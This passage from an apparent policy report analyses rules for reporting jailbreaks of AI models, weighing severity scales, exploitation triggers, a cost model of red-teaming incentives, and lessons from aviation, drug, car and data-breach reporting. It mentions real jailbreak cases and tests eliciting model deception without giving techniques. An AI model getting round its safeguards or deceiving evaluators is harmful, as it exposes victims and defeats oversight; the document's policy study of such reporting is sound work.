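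The scale's criteria would have to change before it could be applied to biology. Breadth matters in cyber misuse because an attack usually has many steps, and a technique that covers more of them is more useful. In biology, a single detailed answer might be the one an attacker lacked, so a narrow jailbreak could deserve the highest grade. Ease of weaponization would also have to account for laboratory work, which skill with prompts can't replace. Separate scales for each field, with a common set of levels, would probably work better than a single formula.

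A grade for a technique also leaves out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is a very different event in a customer service chatbot than in an agent with free access to a company's live systems. The model's developer can grade the jailbreak, but often only the company that built the product knows what the model can access. A reporting rule could let those companies raise the grade for their own product, just as the CJS lets graders raise it for exceptional cases.

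### What software security learned from CVSS

Security teams have used CVSS for nearly two decades, so its record gives some idea of how a jailbreak scale would work. Its base score, from 0 to 10, reflects how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw (for example, whether they need a password or physical access) and how badly a successful attack would affect the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Some of these factors require judgment, so different people can score the same flaw differently.

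CVSS succeeded as a common language. Before it, according to Resilient Cyber, companies wasted effort translating between incompatible systems. AI developers could easily do the same with the CJS, the Forum's system and OWASP's.

CVSS worked much less well as a basis for duties. US federal agencies long used its scores to decide how soon they had to repair a flaw. But a score describes how bad a flaw could be in theory, not whether anyone is attacking it or whether the affected machine is connected to the internet. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced the CVSS-based repair deadlines with a decision procedure that accounts for these circumstances.

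Security teams also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. It bases the estimate on more than 1,400 pieces of information about the flaw. According to Resilient Cyber, organizations that follow it can cover the same risk with one eighth of the repair work that CVSS would require. A similar forecast for jailbreaks would be valuable, but it would need records of which jailbreaks criminals have used, and developers don't publish those.

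The research on CVSS concerns which flaws to fix, where a poor choice leaves systems open to attack. An unnecessary report takes a few hours of work, so a crude severity score may be good enough for deciding what to report to a regulator, even if it is too crude for choosing repairs.

### Duties that depend on actual exploitation

Some laws don't grade severity. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report a vulnerability once a malicious actor is exploiting it, whatever its CVSS score. Exploitation works well as a trigger for a legal duty because evidence can establish it, which leaves less to dispute than a severity grade does. Whether a flaw has been exploited also doesn't change when a competitor releases a better tool. This trigger also keeps the number of reports down, because attackers exploit only some of the flaws that researchers find.

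This kind of trigger could work better for jailbreaks than for software flaws in one respect. A software company usually can't see what happens on its customers' computers. The developer of a hosted model keeps records of conversations and can search them for a newly discovered jailbreak, so it may be able to find out within days whether anyone has already used it. Developers can't do this for models that people download and run themselves, and a search can miss variants of the technique.

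The disadvantage of a duty that begins with exploitation is that it gives a regulator no warning of the first attack, which matters most when that attack could be catastrophic. The duty also needs a minimum severity, because people constantly use jailbreaks to make chatbots swear or write forbidden fiction, and every such use is literally exploitation.

A law could combine the two tests and ask for less severity once misuse has begun.

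*Illustration 4: severity and exploitation together*

*A developer must report a jailbreak of a publicly available model if it is CJS-4, or if it is CJS-2 or higher and the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that someone has used it in an attempt to cause harm.*

Under this rule, a regulator would hear about the few most dangerous jailbreaks before anyone misused them. Whether a jailbreak was CJS-2 or CJS-3 would no longer matter, because the duty at these middle levels would depend on what the developer found in its records. The jailbreak that the hacker used against Mexican government agencies would have been reportable if it was at least CJS-2, regardless of how many people were hurt or how much money the victims lost. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would not have been reportable unless further tests had shown that it unlocked much more than the flaws described in the report.

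## How reporting duties affect internal red-teaming

A duty to report jailbreaks before they cause harm would mostly cover weaknesses that developers find in their own tests. But developers choose how much to test, so the duty could reduce the number of jailbreaks they find. If every serious finding means a filing, questions from a regulator and perhaps evidence for a future lawsuit, a developer can avoid these consequences by testing less thoroughly, recording less, or having lawyers run the tests so that the results stay confidential.

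The duty could also have the opposite effect, because a manager who wants to release a model on schedule can ignore a red-teamer's memo more easily than a finding that the company must send to the state within days. Reports could also help other developers if the agency that receives them passes on warnings. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls founding the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms, because companies kept repeating one another's mistakes without a shared record of them.

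### Why a disclosure duty can reduce testing

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, by the economists Polinsky and Shavell (2010), gives the worry a formal basis. In their model, a firm doesn't know how much harm its product will cause, but it can pay to find out. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes good results and keeps quiet about bad ones. Customers are only somewhat suspicious of a silent firm, because it may never have tested. If disclosure is mandatory, the firm can't hide a bad result, so testing is worth less to it and fewer firms test.

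Some firms still test under mandatory disclosure, because on average they profit more from good results than they lose from bad ones. The public then sees every result, but firms run fewer tests. Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, depending on which effect is larger.

The conclusion is the same if firms are liable only for negligence. If they must pay for all harm however careful they were, the two disclosure rules are equivalent, because customers always receive compensation and so don't need to know the risk. If a government could perfectly control how much firms test, it should require disclosure, but regulators know too little to control testing this well.

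Jailbreaks differ from the products in this model in three ways. A developer loses fewer sales from a report to a confidential government office than from a public warning. A developer can also often fix what it finds, while the firms in the basic model only learn how dangerous their product is, so testing is worth more to a developer. Finally, the victims of a jailbroken model are often not the developer's customers, and the result about full liability depends on the victims being customers. The first two differences weaken the worry for jailbreaks but don't remove it.

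### A small model of the decision to test

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A developer is deciding whether to pay for another round of red-teaming.

- The round costs c and finds a bypass with probability p.
- Fixing the bypass early is worth V to the developer.
- If the developer has to report the finding, this costs R, which includes staff time, dealing with the regulator and the risk that the report helps someone sue.
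- If the developer doesn't test, outsiders find the same bypass with probability q, which costs the developer L.

With testing, the developer expects to gain p(V − R) − c. Without it, the developer expects to lose pqL. Testing therefore pays when

p(V − R + qL) > c

Suppose that p = 0.5, V = 2 and c = 0.4, with all amounts in millions of dollars.

| R | q | L | p(V − R + qL) | Does testing pay? |
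|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | any | 1.00 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 0 | any | 0.25 | No |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.85 | Yes |

A reporting cost of $1.5 million stops the developer from testing if nobody else will find the bypass. With these values of R and L, though, testing becomes worthwhile once outsiders have a 15% chance of finding it. A reporting duty should therefore do little to discourage testing of a popular public chatbot, which outsiders attack constantly, but it could do much more to discourage testing of an internal model that no outsider can reach.

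The effect also depends on what the law requires developers to report. A duty to report findings raises R. Duties to report harm, such as those in the EU and the American states, mostly raise L, because a bypass missed in testing may later cause an incident that the developer has to report. The existing incident laws therefore encourage testing in this model. The EU's Code of Practice also raises R, since a serious finding can oblige a signatory to update its Model Report.

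A duty to report findings would discourage testing most if it covered only bypasses that developers find themselves, and less if it applied no matter who found them. Under the broader rule, a developer would often have to report the bypass even if it had not tested. If q is 0.6, finding the bypass first raises the developer's expected reporting cost by only $0.6 million, because it already had a 60% chance of paying the $1.5 million.

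### Fear of lawsuits and the use of lawyers

The best evidence about companies writing less down comes from those that have suffered cyberattacks. American courts generally let a party to a lawsuit withhold communications made to get legal advice (attorney-client privilege) and documents prepared because a lawsuit is likely (work-product immunity). Companies therefore often have an outside law firm hire the technical investigators, hoping that one of these protections will cover their findings.

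For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers who handled breaches always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in less than 5% of cases, because the report would have to document all the mistakes.

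Court decisions in 2020 and 2021 made this worse by casting doubt on whether the protections covered such reports. One lawyer said that about three quarters of investigations produced a written report before a 2020 ruling involving the bank Capital One, and that at most a quarter did afterwards. In *Privilege Under Pressure*, the pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2025) reports more recent advice from two lawyers at Greenberg Traurig that companies should assume privilege will not cover their communications with investigators.

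Security problems are also harder to fix without a written report. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, technical staff lose the evidence they need to ask management for money, and investigators complained that lawyers garbled their recommendations when passing them on. Lawyers were also least likely to want a report when a company's security had been very poor and it had the most to learn.

The findings are more reassuring about tests that companies run before any breach, which are closer to red-teaming. Most interviewees thought the risk that companies would test less was more theoretical than real, because preventing a break-in was worth far more than avoiding an embarrassing document. The interviews support the worry about records much more strongly. Even with these tests, some lawyers toned down alarming assessments, and one told a security firm to leave a very bad one in draft.

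These interviews can't show how common each practice is, and they didn't include companies' own general counsels, who may influence whether a test takes place. The lawyers were also responding to the threat of lawsuits, and a duty to report to a regulator may work differently. Some did ask for a written report when a client's regulators would want to see one. A reporting duty could therefore lead to records that lawyers would otherwise prevent, especially if it specified what the developer had to write down.

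AI developers face similar legal pressure. McGregor cites a March 2026 verdict in which a jury found Meta and Google liable in a social media addiction case, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits are pending. Records of harm can help plaintiffs, so many companies instead record complaints, bugs and model flaws, which serves some of the same purposes without using the words "harm" or "incident". A red team's log of jailbreaks could easily become a record of this kind.

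McGregor advises companies to have in-house lawyers turn incident data into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This is probably better than collecting nothing, and a lawyer who works with the engineers every day should understand them better than an outside firm does. But Schwarcz and colleagues found that technical advice got lost in a similar arrangement, and a regulator would see only the requirements, not the failures behind them.

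*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) similarly predicts that developers may be reluctant to disclose stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards. This prediction is plausible, but it is about disclosure. No study appears to have measured whether reporting duties lead AI developers to test less or record less.

### Evidence from aviation

Other industries have decades of experience with incident reporting. Wei and Heim review much of it but do not try to calculate whether the benefits of reporting exceed the costs.

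Their leading example of voluntary reporting is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, pays for it, but NASA runs it. Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants and mechanics tell NASA about situations they think compromised safety. NASA removes their names, and the FAA generally can't use the reports to punish anyone.

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975. The yearly number grew from about 3,000 to 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, and Wei and Heim say the system has revealed hazards that no other source had shown. These figures have no comparison group, so they can't show how many reports a punitive system would have received. But pilots have a strong incentive to report. According to Dyer, in *Aviation Safety and Reporting System (ASRS) in Jeopardy*, a pilot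 who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within 10 days can avoid a penalty, although the FAA may still record the violation.

American railroads tried to copy the system, also with NASA running it. Only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective. Confidentiality and a neutral operator were therefore not enough to get most companies to take part. Wei and Heim attribute aviation's success partly to the FAA's early work with the industry on the design. They doubt that AI developers would cooperate as readily, because they compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Labor unions also help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs, and the AI industry has almost no unions.

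The aviation evidence concerns people who report what they already know. A pilot notices a near collision while flying, but a developer has to spend money to find a jailbreak. Protection from punishment may make an engineer more willing to report a known bypass without making the company more willing to search for one. The aviation model applies best to individual employees and contractors, who, like pilots, may know about a danger and fear that reporting it will hurt their careers.

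### Evidence from medicine

In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to submit incident reports if the reports were protected from use in court. This shows that fear of liability matters to them, although the survey measured only what they said they would do. Another study found that 82% of the safety incidents reported in a hospital had harmed nobody, and less than 1% had caused major harm. A system that collected only the worst cases would miss most of what hospitals could learn from, and the same is probably true of jailbreaks.

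Mandatory reporting has also produced a lot of information. By one estimate, manufacturers file 90% of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) main database, because the law requires them to. But doctors and patients notice many side effects after a drug is on sale, so a manufacturer can't keep those effects hidden by not looking for them.

An FDA rule that Polinsky and Shavell mention is a closer parallel to jailbreak testing. Companies studying a new drug must report any finding from animal tests that suggests a significant risk to people, so the duty begins before any patient is hurt. Companies can't avoid this duty by skipping the tests, because since 1938 they have had to show that a drug is safe before selling it. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, recounts that Congress imposed this requirement after an untested medicine killed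 more than 100 people.

The drug rules suggest that a duty to report test findings can work if the testing is also mandatory. Unlike those rules, the American AI laws don't require developers to prove a model safe before release, so developers can more easily respond to a reporting duty by testing less.

### Evidence from cars and data breaches

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, requires developers of automated driving systems to submit accident data within one day. Gailmard and colleagues say this helps the agency find software flaws quickly and supports timely recalls, but they give no figures for its effect on safety or on how much the developers test.

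The crash-reporting rule is a poor guide to jailbreak testing. A crash on a public road often leaves a damaged car, witnesses and perhaps a police report, so a company that hides one is likely to be caught (q is close to 1 in the model above). A jailbreak found in a private test may leave only a file on the developer's own computers. The rule is a better guide to attacks that use a jailbroken model, because those also leave victims.

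NHTSA's rules were once unclear about which documents on safety defects conventional carmakers had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that defects existed, answered in confusing language or said that the problems did not concern safety. One later voluntarily recalled vehicles for the problems NHTSA had identified. A rule on "serious jailbreaks" that did not define "serious" would invite the same arguments.

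The best numbers on the effects of reporting duties come from data breach laws. Kesari (2023), as reported by Wei and Heim, studied US state laws that require companies to disclose stolen personal data. Requiring companies to report breaches to the state attorney general reduced consumers' identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred careless practices.

Some of these laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key, which made the encryption useless. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

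These results support the argument that a reporting duty can improve behavior. But the study counted complaints, not security tests, and the duty applied to thefts that had already happened. In the model, breach laws raise L, the loss from missing a weakness that somebody else then exploits. The results therefore suggest that California, New York and Illinois could improve safety by requiring reports of smaller harms than they do now. They provide much less support for a duty to report findings from private tests, which would raise R.

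### Exempting planned tests

The most direct way to protect red-teaming is to exempt its findings from reporting. SB 53 does this for evaluations designed to elicit deception by a model, and the EU's research exemption may have a similar effect. In the formal model, the exemption returns R to zero, which makes testing worthwhile again.

A developer could abuse this exemption by calling almost anything a test. It might release a new model to 50,000 customers as a "research preview" and treat every jailbreak those customers found as the result of a planned evaluation. It could also describe its whole monitoring program as one continuous test. The encryption loophole suggests that companies would use such an exemption well beyond its purpose.

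A law could exempt internal red-teaming from reporting only if the developer had described the test in writing beforehand, with named testers and a fixed end date. The exemption could also end if the bypass still worked on a public model after, say, 30 days. The developer would then have a reason to fix bypasses quickly, and the state would receive reports only of those that stayed open. The 30 days would have to start when testers found the bypass, because if they started with an internal report, the developer could avoid the deadline by never writing one.

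An exemption also deprives the regulator of information about how often safeguards fail. A yearly summary of exempt findings could provide some of that information with little extra work.

### Protecting reports from use in lawsuits

A law could instead require the report and reduce the legal risk of making it. Gailmard and colleagues propose safe harbors, which would shield companies from punishment if they reported promptly and openly and had not been willfully negligent. Of the 11 American reporting systems they compare, several protect people who report voluntarily. For example, doctors who report drug side effects are protected from civil lawsuits.

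Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping investigators' work confidential whether or not a lawyer hired them, and in return requiring the company to hand over specific technical evidence. For a jailbreak, the red team's frank analysis could stay out of court, while the regulator would receive the date, the model, the severity and the status of the fix. The developer would have much less reason to involve lawyers in its tests.

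A developer could abuse legal protection for reports by reporting a dangerous jailbreak, leaving it unfixed and citing the report as a defense when someone gets hurt. It could also copy damaging business records into its red-team files to keep them from plaintiffs. To prevent such abuse, the law could protect only the report and the analysis, so that a plaintiff could still use other evidence to prove that the developer knew about the jailbreak and did nothing.

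Aviation's immunity also excludes deliberate or criminal acts, and a pilot can use it only once every five years. The five-year limit would work badly for AI, because a careful developer may find several serious jailbreaks in a month. Making immunity depend on fixing the jailbreak promptly would work better.

Protection from liability for the harm itself would go much too far. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. An Anthropic spokesperson called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", and OpenAI later backed away from it.

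Such a shield would reduce R, but it would also reduce what a developer gains by preventing harm. If it cut V from 2 to 0.5 and both R and L to zero, the expected benefit of testing would be $0.25 million. This is less than the $0.4 million cost, so the developer would stop testing even though reporting had become free.

### Safe harbors for outside testers

Protecting outside researchers affects the developer's incentives through q. When researchers can look for jailbreaks more freely, they are more likely to find one the developer has missed, which gives the developer a stronger reason to look first. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested in September 2024, recommends both whistleblower protections and safe harbors for outside evaluators, arguing that these can reveal more than developers disclose themselves.

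*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out conditions for a safe harbor of this kind. The safe harbor would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and from losing their accounts, but only if they followed published rules, disclosed their findings responsibly and did not misuse sensitive information. Testers might have to prove afterwards that they had met these conditions. Developers could offer much of this protection by contract before any legislature acted.

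The main reason to make protection for researchers conditional is that a criminal caught jailbreaking a model could claim to be one. Requiring testers to submit each finding within a few days would make that claim harder to fake. Developers could also abuse the protection by writing rules so narrow that few useful tests qualify. Bounty programs that keep findings secret weaken the protection's effect too, because a bypass harms the developer less when the outsiders who find it can't discuss it.

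### Confidential and aggregated reports

Keeping a report confidential reduces R without eliminating the report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers how much to publish when outside evaluators work inside a developer. Publishing nothing carries the least risk of exposing vulnerabilities and may make developers more willing to admit evaluators. Publishing a rating or a short report tells the public more, and a standard rating would make developers easier to compare.

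*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) favors publishing combined results from jailbreak tests and sharing detailed evidence only with affected organizations and authorized reviewers. It notes that voluntary disclosures in cybersecurity are often incomplete and that formal reporting rules can make them more specific. A law could similarly require a confidential report for each of the worst jailbreaks and a public yearly total for the rest.

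Jailbreak totals are easy to abuse. A developer could hide one disastrous bypass among 200 trivial ones, or halve its testing and present the resulting fall in jailbreaks as progress. The FAA made a similar mistake after the government fired three quarters of its air traffic controllers in 1981. Moore (1987) describes in *Aviation Safety* how the agency often cited a fall in reported near misses between aircraft as a sign that flying was as safe as before, or safer.

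The number of near misses had been rising. A consumer group used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the original reports from three of the FAA's nine regions, and found that the agency's database omitted many near misses. The FAA later raised its count from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984. Whether or not the undercount was intentional, it had made the agency look better. According to Moore, the FAA entered reports only after investigating them, and never investigated some of them.

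Gailmard and colleagues note that readers can't tell from reports how large a risk is unless they know how much activity produced those reports. Developers should therefore publish the amount of testing alongside the number of findings. If a developer finds 40 serious jailbreaks in 10,000 hours of testing one year and 10 in 1,000 hours the next, the total has fallen by 75%, but the rate has risen from 4 to 10 per thousand hours. Even this comparison works only if the testers were about equally skilled in both years.

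Someone outside the agency should also be able to check the original reports. The consumer group could do so under a public-records law, but California and New York exempt AI incident reports from their public-records laws. An independent auditor with access to the confidential files could check them instead.

It also matters which agency receives the reports. Wei and Heim find that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might make them look bad. NASA, which collects pilots' safety reports, has no such motive and can't punish a pilot. Reports in California and Illinois can reach an attorney general who can sue, so a developer in either state has less protection than a pilot.

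### Mandatory testing

Requiring developers to test their models stops them from avoiding a reporting duty by not looking for problems. Polinsky and Shavell's theory supports this approach, and drug regulation uses it. The EU has partly adopted it, since signatories of the Code of Practice must test whether a model's safeguards withstand jailbreaking.

A developer that is required to test can abuse the rule by testing badly. Suppose it can choose how thorough the test is, with R = 1.5 and q = 0 as before. The thorough round costs $0.4 million and has an expected benefit of $0.25 million, so the developer loses $0.15 million. A token test that costs $0.05 million and has a 2% chance of finding the bypass has an expected benefit of $0.01 million, so the developer loses only $0.04 million. It therefore runs the token test, satisfies the law and almost certainly has nothing to report.

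More detailed rules help only up to a point. Polinsky and Shavell mention that American bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but need not test them with a heavier one or check whether the brake cables last. Jailbreak methods change much faster than bicycle brakes, so a fixed list of attacks would soon contain only those that every developer had learned to block.

The law could instead require a minimum effort, such as a number of expert hours, and have outsiders do part of the testing. A regulator should choose or at least approve the outsiders, because a developer that picks its own testers can hire those who find the least. Skilled outside teams could also check a developer's reports, since the UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks within hours. If such a team quickly finds a jailbreak after the developer has reported none, the regulator has good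 reason to ask how hard the developer looked.

### Whistleblower protection

Whistleblower protections discourage developers from hiding jailbreaks they find, because a manager who suppresses a finding risks having someone on the red team report it to the authorities. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for staff who work on critical safety risks. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the company must give an employee who uses it monthly updates and report the disclosures to its board every quarter. The directors may therefore learn of a serious bypass that middle managers would have preferred to hide.

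The protection is fairly weak. California's labor commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, which is a small amount for a company with over $500 million in revenue. The employee can also sue for damages, which may deter the company more. Any covered employee can report anonymously in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe that there is a violation or a danger. An employee who reported an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore be unprotected if the company identified them.

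Both employers and employees could abuse the system. An employee who expects to be fired might report a trivial jailbreak to make the dismissal look like retaliation, or might file a complaint that many people will read and that contains a working method for making a weapon. Requiring reasonable cause limits false alarms, and an agency could ask for a description of the danger first and collect the method separately.

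SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors. A company could abuse this gap by moving its most sensitive red-teaming to an outside firm, forbidding the firm to discuss the results, and telling as few of its own safety staff as possible. Extending the protections to contractors and evaluation companies would close most of the gap.

Even under a strong whistleblower law, a manager who fears leaks can decide not to commission a red-teaming test, which leaves employees with no jailbreak to report. They could tell the authorities that the company had stopped testing, but stopping would be a violation only if a law or the company's own published framework required the tests.
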